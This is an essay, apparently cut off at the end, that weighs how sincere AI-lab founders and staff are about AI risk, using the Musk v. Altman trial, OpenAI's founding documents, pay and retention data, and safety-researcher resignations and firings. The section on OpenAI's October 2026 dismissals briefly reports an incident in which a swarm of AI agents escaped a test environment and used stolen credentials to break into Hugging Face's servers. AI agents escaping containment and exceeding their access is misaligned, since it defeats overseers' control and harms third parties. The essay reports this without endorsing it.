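According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, Sutskever gathered about seventy pages of internal messages for OpenAI's board before it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Tech Brew reported that one of his memos lists what he saw as Altman's consistent patterns of behaviour, beginning with "Lying". He concluded that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". In his notes from his years at OpenAI, which run to more than 200 pages, Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

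Amodei's notes describe a dispute over the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and help it instead. When Microsoft was negotiating its investment in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

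The two men were never close, and they reached similar conclusions separately, before either had a competing company to promote. Fortune (2025) had already reported, drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's work, that Sutskever did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". The two men are therefore unlikely to have invented their distrust later to help their businesses. But Farrow and Marantz acknowledge that neither collection contains a conclusive piece of evidence, and that many of the incidents might look minor on their own.

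The memos are about Altman's honesty and show little about whether he believes AI is dangerous. If he tells people what they want to hear, neither his warnings nor his reassurances are strong evidence of his beliefs. Mowshowitz thinks Altman talked about risk when it helped him and played it down when it did not. He also suspects Altman was candid about the danger for longer than was good for the business, but says this is not obvious, because OpenAI also had to keep employees who wanted to work somewhere noble.

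In 2023 OpenAI announced a safety team led by Jan Leike and Sutskever, warning of human extinction and promising the team a fifth of the company's computing power. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that this was "a pretty effective retention tool".

In 2017, Page Hedley, then a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, presented ways to avoid an AI arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Brockman reportedly responded with the opposite idea, that OpenAI could make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described a scheme in which every nation would have to fund the company because it would be dangerous not to. Executives discussed the plan with at least one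 potential donor but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

If the account is accurate, Brockman was proposing to use governments' fear of AI directly to raise money. OpenAI had recruited people who worried about an arms race, and losing them would have hurt the company. Hedley said Altman always gave more weight to losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. The way the plan ended suggests that a recruitment pitch can restrain a company's leaders even if only the recruits believe it.

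OpenAI told *The New Yorker* that this description of the discussions was "ridiculous" and that people had at most talked in general terms about encouraging cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. Brockman has said he was not serious. Clark now works for Anthropic and may be glad to see a competitor embarrassed, but *The New Yorker* said it had also reviewed documents from the time.

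Altman told Farrow and Marantz that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff", but said OpenAI would still run safety projects. When they asked to interview researchers who worked on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon objected that the alignment team, which works on making AI do what people intend, was one of the company's largest research programmes. According to AI Directory, Altman admitted mistakes in a blog post on April 11, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 board dispute. That month he also called for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* pointed out that he and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms.

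### The trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of persuading him to fund a charity, to which he gave $38 million, and then turning it into a business that enriched them. OpenAI tried to show that Musk had known about the for-profit plan, had wanted control, and was suing because he regretted missing out on the money, as RTÉ reported. Each side argued that the other's talk of benefiting humanity hid a financial motive. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, tried to keep the larger subject of AI risk out of the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

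The most revealing exhibit was Brockman's private journal. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reported that he asked himself the title question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In notes from November 6, 2017, he wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they started a company three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The entries show that he wanted to be rich and was uneasy about deceiving people, but not whether he feared AI.

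The same notes describe a conversation with Zilis about why Musk would not put his personal fortune into OpenAI if he really thought AGI would arrive first and "change everything". Whether Zilis or Brockman raised the question, someone close to Musk was judging his belief by what he would give up for it, which is the test that signaling theory recommends. His refusal is only moderate evidence that he didn't believe this, since he also thought OpenAI would probably fail.

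Witnesses also raised doubts about both sides. On May 7 the jury heard from a former safety employee, a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and an expert on nonprofits. Each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Another OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman had an obvious interest in telling this story, but it fits the fear that Sutskever and Brockman put in writing in 2017.

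In a private text exchange from February 2023, also among the exhibits, Altman told Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, and Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026). Musk had no audience to impress, but he had a reason to justify his attacks. By OpenAI's account, he started his own AI company the following month.

On May 18 the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims after deliberating for less than two hours. They found that he had sued too late, so they never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", as Fortune (2026) reported. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that jurors also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by hiring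 away its staff for a rival business.

The reason for the verdict bears slightly on Musk's honesty, but not on whether Altman and Brockman meant what they said about benefiting humanity. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* explained that Musk had known about OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure years before he sued, which fits badly with his portrayal of himself as a deceived donor. OpenAI now says on its website that the jury ruled against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence" and that the court has affirmed the verdict. A reader could easily think the jury found that the company had stayed true to its mission, but it made no such finding. Musk said he would appeal.

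Brockman and Musk had both wanted to keep the moral high ground. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) said both sides seemed to be giving up the "moral high ground."

### One speaker, several audiences

A private document is most useful when an outsider can compare it with what the same person told somebody else. This comparison is much better at confirming sincerity than at exposing pretence, because sincere people also adapt to their listeners. Suppose a sincere founder mentions the danger to a sympathetic audience 90% of the time and to an unsympathetic one 40% of the time, while an insincere founder does so 80% and 5% of the time, and that for each kind of founder the two choices are independent. If the two kinds are equally likely to begin with, a founder who warns both audiences is nine times as likely to be sincere as insincere,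 but one who warns only the sympathetic audience still has a 42% chance of being sincere.

Altman's references to the Manhattan Project show the difficulty of judging motives. In 2015 he proposed such a project to Musk as a way to get ahead of Google. In the summer of 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." Landymore reported that an official who looked into the claim concluded it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

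Altman named a different rival to each listener, which suggests that he chose it for effect. In both conversations he also maintained that AGI was coming and that OpenAI, or the laboratory that became OpenAI, should be in the lead. He may have believed this, or it may simply have been his pitch. Comparing the two conversations can't show which, because Musk and the government were both possible sources of money. A better test would be what he said to an audience that had nothing to give him, or to one that would punish him for the warning.

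Sutskever looks better in this comparison. He discussed catastrophic scenarios with his co-founders in 2016, proposed reducing existential risk as the company's mission in 2017, warned a donor that the donor could become a dictator, and tied his complaints about Altman to safety in 2023. Several of these messages risked his position or OpenAI's funding. His concern was probably sincere, but it was also useful, and he recommended openness because it helped with hiring.

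### Who chose the documents

Litigants selected most of these papers, and each side left out context that helped the other. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor". The fuller call notes show he was discussing how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company. The lawyers also quoted Brockman's conclusion that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. Earlier in the same notes, Sutskever says his preferences are "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. OpenAI published these longer extracts because they helped its case, and it also left parts out.

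The court's transcript of "Honest Thoughts" differs from OpenAI's. In the court's version, Sutskever and Brockman write of their final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", but in OpenAI's version it is "even the non-solicit agreement". OpenAI also dates Altman's reply to the afternoon of September 20, while the court record dates it to the following morning. Neither difference matters much here, but a single changed word can affect an argument about motive.

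The most candid messages may never have reached a court. Sutskever sent his 2023 memos to the board as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk, but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email". People write more carefully when they expect outsiders to read their messages, and the founders of later companies have seen OpenAI's messages end up in court.

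A private email can also be a sales pitch, as most of Altman's to Musk were. Its writer isn't addressing the public but may still need the support of the donor, recruit or colleague who reads it. Brockman's journal comes closest to having no audience, but even there he was rehearsing what to tell Musk.

No comparable collection of founding papers is public for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence or Meta. OpenAI may look more calculating than those companies only because one of its founders sued it. Amodei's 200 pages describe how Altman ran OpenAI, but outsiders have no similar record of how Amodei described the danger to the first people he asked to join or fund Anthropic.

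## Hiring, pay, retention and resignations

Court papers show that OpenAI's founders used their mission to recruit researchers in 2015 and raised pay as soon as DeepMind prepared counteroffers. Their emails show what they hoped the mission would do. Pay, job moves and resignations can show whether it worked, because workers sometimes give up money to serve a mission they care about or to leave an employer when they lose faith in its mission.

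### What a mission is worth in wages

Economists call the extra pay that would persuade someone to take the less attractive of two jobs a compensating wage difference. Dangerous or unpleasant work has to pay more, and attractive work can pay less. Suppose a researcher would accept $200,000 a year less to work at a laboratory with a safety mission than at an otherwise identical one without it. If a rival without the mission offers her $1 million, she will stay for anything above $800,000. A laboratory that keeps her for $850,000 saves $150,000 compared with matching the offer. An outsider who knows both figures and sees her stay can conclude that the mission is worth at least $150,000 a year to her. If she left, the outsider could conclude that it was worth less than that.

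Researchers differ in how much they care about the mission. Suppose there are five, who would give up nothing, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000 for it. The rival offers each of them $1 million, and the laboratory has to pay all its hires equally.

| Researchers the laboratory needs | Pay for each | Saving on each | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 2 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
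| 3 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 4 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 5 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

A laboratory has to pay everyone what it takes to hire the least committed person it needs. A small laboratory can fill its posts with people who care a great deal about its mission, so it can pay each of them much less than it otherwise would. As it grows, it has to hire people who care less, and this saving shrinks to nothing, even though some of its staff would still work for much less.

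The gap in pay measures what workers think of the mission, so an employer who convincingly faked a mission would save as much on pay as a sincere one. Real jobs also differ in ways other than mission. A researcher may accept lower pay to work with particular colleagues, to publish freely or to have more computing power. She may also expect her employer's shares to rise.

### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta was hiring for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, as OODA Loop reported. Pay in the field was already high. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, the best-paid people earned up to $500,000 by 2017, and packages for top software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. To fend off recruiters, OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, gave its staff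 more shares than its competitors did, and let new employees' shares vest sooner. (Shares vest when the employee has worked long enough to own them.)

Dario Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He added that his employees were staying anyway.

This was probably in part a compensating wage difference, but the fair policy was also the cheaper one. Paying an extra $1 million each to ten people with offers from Meta would have cost Anthropic $10 million, while paying the same to 500 equally good colleagues would have cost $500 million. An employer interested only in profit would also have refused to match the offers if it expected to lose few people. Amodei's refusal is therefore evidence that he was confident of keeping his staff, but it is weak evidence of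 his motives.

His staff may not have sacrificed anything either. An engineer with $1 million of Anthropic shares who turned down $4 million from Meta would come out ahead if the shares more than quadrupled. Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November 2026 with a market value of about $1.76 trillion, so employees who refused Meta and kept their shares have probably done very well. Outsiders don't know what these employees expected in 2025, and so can't tell whether they thought they were giving something up.

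Anthropic's advertised pay also does not look like that of an employer relying on goodwill. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for the company's staff software engineers, excluding any shares.

### Who stays and who moves

Two firms that collect public career information have compared the developers. A report on technology jobs by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) highlighted Anthropic's success in keeping its employees. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten firms.

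| Company | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not given |

The Zeki ratio for DeepMind is from the third quarter of 2026, and the other three are from 2025.

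The retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, put Anthropic's headcount at just 85, evidently at the start of 2023. If SignalFire's Anthropic group had about 100 people, the company's lead of two percentage points over DeepMind comes to two people. Its lead over OpenAI is probably too large to be due to chance.

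An 80% retention rate is also less unusual than it sounds. SignalFire (2026) found attrition of about 9% among engineers at twelve large technology companies. If that is an annual rate, about 83% would remain after two years. The comparison is rough because new hires tend to leave sooner than established staff, but it shows that a company can keep its engineers without a safety mission. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) identified Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in retaining top engineers.

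SignalFire also counted moves between the developers in 2025. Eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who went the other way, and from DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Size accounts for some of this. Late in 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic 300, so if everyone had been equally likely to switch, the ratio between those two would have been about 2.6 to 1. A fast-growing company also has more vacancies to fill. SignalFire attributed the moves to Anthropic being "the hot new startup", though it still found the scale of the shift striking.

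Growth affects Zeki's ratios too, because a company that hires many people will have many arrivals for each departure even if its staff are unhappy. We can estimate the size of this effect from the growth rates in the table. Suppose Anthropic starts a year with 100 researchers and engineers and gains a net 152. At 22 arrivals per departure, it gains a net 21 people for each one who leaves, so about 7 leave during the year. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures. These figures are only approximate because the ratios and growth rates cover different periods, but Anthropic seems to lose a much smaller share of its staff, and growth explains only a little of its lead.

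People who left DeepMind for another AI developer may have been drawn by the new employer's mission or by its shares. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the reasons for the recent departures included cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the race, low morale, and the attraction of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta has given the mildest warnings about AI of the three, yet it attracted almost as many of the people who left as Anthropic did.

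Anthropic's public listing will help show whether people stayed there for their shares or for the mission. If they stayed for the shares, more should leave once their shares have vested and they are free to sell, whereas many who stayed for the mission should remain even after becoming rich.

### The Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It named the team Superalignment and put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge. The announcement warned that such systems could kill or enslave people, and admitted that OpenAI had no way to stop one from "going rogue". It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models.)

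The announcement was also a job advertisement. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* quotes the announcement's closing appeal for "excellent ML researchers and engineers to join us". Compute was a large part of the job's value to people who wanted to do this work, since they couldn't test their ideas without it. Leike later said the promise of compute had also helped to keep staff. Recruits had to commit by taking the job, while OpenAI could provide the compute gradually over four years.

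About six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the company did not give the team the share it had promised. They said the team got far less than 20% in quarterly budgets, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

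The promise was too vague to enforce easily. One source said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. "Secured to date" also fixed the amount at the level of July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises *The New Yorker*'s finding that the team received 1–2%. At an even 5% a year, the team should have had about 4% after ten months. The allocation could have been on schedule only if most of the compute was due later, and OpenAI closed the team before then.

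Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike publicly and said OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as its models became more consequential. They favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing over theoretical work on future ones. Reasonable people could side with them in this disagreement about research strategy, but it did not explain why a team had not received the compute it was publicly promised. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

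The failure could mean that OpenAI never intended to keep the promise, or that the people who meant it lost power. Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his place on the board. They said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, which fits the second explanation. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start, which fits the first. Both explanations may be partly true. Sutskever and Leike very probably meant what they announced, while the executives who controlled the chips may have regarded it as an aspiration or as useful publicity. For an applicant in 2023, who at OpenAI allocated the chips mattered more than whether its leaders were sincere, but she probably could not have found out.

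OpenAI lost safety researchers over the broken promise. At least six besides Leike left in the months around his resignation. By August, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

### What people gave up to leave

A resignation is a signal from one person, and its strength depends on what that person gives up. Lawfare made this argument about Sutskever and Leike, saying that OpenAI was perhaps the best place for researchers who seriously feared AI to work on the problem, so their departure was hard to dismiss as office politics.

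Leike's loss was smaller than this suggests, because he soon joined Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, where he could continue similar work. His move is good evidence that he thought worse of OpenAI than of Anthropic, but not that he thought frontier developers should stop, since he went to work for another one.

Kokotajlo risked more when he left in 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". OpenAI was then making departing employees sign a promise never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the promise existed. It told staff that they would lose their vested shares if they refused to sign, and it could take back the shares of anyone who signed and then broke the promise. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which could have cost him $2 million, according to Alexander.

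After Vox revealed the terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and he offered to correct the agreements of former employees who were worried. OpenAI might never have carried out the threat, but Kokotajlo had to decide before Altman made this statement, and the strength of Kokotajlo's signal depends on what he expected to lose at the time.

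The terms also made the silence of other former employees less informative. Suppose half of the people who leave a company have serious safety concerns, and 60% of those would say so if they were free to. If a leaver says nothing, an outsider can lower their estimate of the chance that she was concerned from 50% to 29%. But if the threat of losing their shares means that only 10% of worried leavers speak, the estimate falls only to 47%. While the terms applied, OpenAI could not fairly cite silence as reassurance, although its critics could not treat it as proof of concern either.

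Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He complained about restrictions on what he could publish. He also wanted to warn people about AI from outside, because such claims "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry" (Fortune, 2024).

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* reports that he left the AI industry, writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," explaining that he had been there for four months and that employees' shares begin to vest after six.

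Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. The amount isn't public, but he resigned almost exactly two months before the shares began trading, and someone who wanted both attention and the money could have waited until then. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares vested. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest in the industry. He also became famous, though he could hardly have counted on his resignation post getting more than 100 million views.

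His resignation is therefore strong evidence that he believes what he says. He defends Anthropic's honesty but criticizes its conduct. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and that this was no marketing stunt. He had worked alongside them and no longer had a reason to protect them. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also worried that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping people justify going faster. His warning about cutting corners is a forecast, and his sacrifice shows how strongly he believed it but not whether it is right.

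Some resignations are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's work on safeguards, left in February 2026 with a letter warning of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. The letter is weak evidence against Anthropic, because it doesn't accuse the company of anything specific and a person can leave a job out of worry about the world. Many commentators still took it to mean that Anthropic had compromised on safety, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026).

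### What can be learned from those who stay

Thousands of worried people have not resigned, including Anthropic's alignment lead. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) recorded that the day after Coxon left, the lead publicly agreed with him and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems with human values. Anthropic was about three weeks from publishing its prospectus. A senior employee who says this at such a time risks annoying his employer and, if investors are alarmed, lowering the value of any shares he holds, so the remark is better evidence of sincere concern than it would be in a recruitment talk.

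Motives are much harder to infer when employees stay. *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites an estimate by the investment platform Hill.com that Anthropic's listing left about 600 employees with more than $100 million each and made millionaires of over 5,000 people. The article puts the voluntary departure rate at 1%. Someone with that much money at stake might stay because she thinks she can make AI safer from inside, because she doesn't believe the warnings, or because she is waiting for her shares to vest. She might also have all three motives.

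Fearing extinction weakens the incentive to build a fortune less than one might expect. If a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone before she can spend her money, a $100 million holding still has an expected value of $75 million to her, so she can be frightened and still find the money worth waiting for.

Large shareholdings also affect which opinions remain inside the company. The people who think it is behaving recklessly are the most likely to leave, so those who remain will tend to trust it more, partly because of who left. Debaters in experiments came to believe the side they had to argue, and an employee with a fortune in shares has a stronger reason than they did to find her employer's arguments convincing.

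Outsiders will learn more from what wealthy employees do once they can sell their shares. Someone who sells most of her shares and keeps working no longer needs the job for money, so mission, status or enjoyment must be keeping her there. If she then says the company is careful, her claim will deserve more weight than it does now. The founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth is similar evidence about their motives, although people who plan to donate a fortune still have a reason to want a large one.

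### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Employees also learn from what happens to colleagues who raise concerns. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident, which it disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

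The three published a four-page letter on October 8, and each gave a separate account. Forlini (2026) compared these accounts with OpenAI's in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| | Reason for the dismissal, as the researcher described it |
|---|---|
| **Korbak** | OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was because of the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. |
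| **Wang** | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. |
| **Balesni** | He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. |

They denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on September 1 that people were worried about whether OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

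OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. In a public statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required "a high degree of trust". It gave no further details.

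Both accounts can be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while telling an auditor something the auditor needs to know. OpenAI's denial is weak evidence, because a company would deny punishing dissent whether it had done so or had caught three people mishandling secrets. The researchers also have reputations to protect, but their accounts include details that OpenAI could contradict, such as Wang's request to the IT department, and giving checkable details is risky for someone who is lying. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not giving details of its own.

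OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that in 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team and an ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety for a time. A second case makes a pattern more plausible, but safety researchers talk to outside experts more than most employees do, so they would be disciplined under strict confidentiality rules more often even if OpenAI applied the rules fairly.

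Later events could be better evidence than either statement. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. If METR keeps its access, that will count in OpenAI's favour. The three also said current employees were afraid to speak up. If they are right, the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, have the same effect as the old exit agreements did, in that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's remaining safety staff who keep quiet are satisfied or scared.

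### Anthropic after 5,000 employees

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and its first employees were mostly people who already feared AI. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan in November 2026 that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023. Even if all 300 had stayed, they would be at most 6% of the present staff. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates from the company's age and growth that half of its employees have been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

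The kinds of jobs on offer have also changed. Fore reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was advertising more than 500 jobs, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. SignalFire found the same trend across six frontier laboratories. They had come to resemble large technology companies in sales, marketing and design, and employed proportionally more recruiters, accountants and lawyers. Few people choose a career in sales because of catastrophic risk, though salespeople may care about it as much as researchers do.

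Amodei has reportedly worried that money will attract people who don't care about the mission. Fore, citing Axios, writes that interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had honestly answered he would not be happy.

The question is a poor filter because candidates can give the right answer without believing it. Some pay more than $4,000 for private interview coaching, and a coach can easily supply that answer. The candidate who admitted that he wanted the shares to keep their value may have been more honest than many who passed. An employer could identify believers by offering lower pay, since only people who valued the mission would accept. But Anthropic could hardly have hired thousands of people that way while competing with Meta and OpenAI. Like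 the laboratory that needed all five researchers, it has to pay enough to attract people who care little about the mission.

Newer employees also have more to lose from caution. Suppose an early employee received shares when they were worth $5 each and a recent one received them at $100. If Anthropic paused a product and the price fell to $50, the early employee's shares would still be worth ten times their original value, while the recent employee's would have lost half of theirs. Kedrosky makes a related point about employees joining at different share prices, but he gives no figures for what they hold.

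Staff who joined a company out of fear about AI's dangers can restrain it, as OpenAI's employees reportedly did in 2017 over a plan to play governments against one another. They have less power when they are a small minority, when they are easy to replace, and when most of their colleagues would lose money if the company listened to them.

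## Investors, share sales and company structure

Anthropic's newer employees stand to lose a lot from caution because investors value its shares very highly. The first funders of frontier laboratories put in a few million dollars, some because the technology frightened them. By November 2026, the buyers of laboratory shares included chipmakers and the general public, and a single share sale had raised more than $100 billion.

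### Money from people who were afraid

DeepMind's founders met their first large investor, Peter Thiel, in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to organise. Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was starting to fund work on AI's dangers. Musk said in 2014 that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to earn a return. Such an investment lets the investor watch the laboratory, but it also helps the laboratory move faster. The investor may reply that someone less worried would have invested instead.

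Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. The founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google agreed, but never published the board's membership or decisions. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had turned them down. The leaders reportedly thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

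The founders' request is some evidence of concern, since a board with real power would have restricted them too. Google's agreement is evidence of very little, because once the sale closed, Google owned the company and the founders had little left to withhold if the board did nothing.

A donation is a clearer signal of motive than an investment, because a donor gets no shares. The roughly $38 million that Musk gave OpenAI was a sunk cost, but a small one for a man with more than $10 billion. It was also far less than the public had heard. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) quotes an email in which Musk rejected the founders' plan to raise $100 million, because they needed "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI says it received less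 than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, together about a seventh of the announced figure.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which gives away Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years and received a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over safety, and few other funders are known to have obtained a formal right for that purpose.

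Anthropic's first investors came largely from the same circle. Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave to effective altruist causes, led a $580 million round in April 2022. His companies supplied about $500 million of it. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Anthropic had no product when these people invested. Several of them had worried about AI for years, a concern the founders shared, so concern about catastrophe very probably helped the company raise its first $700 million. But the price FTX paid implied that Anthropic was worth about $6 billion, and the company was worth about 280 times that after its first day of trading, so an investor who cared only about money and foresaw that growth would have bought the same shares.

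### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

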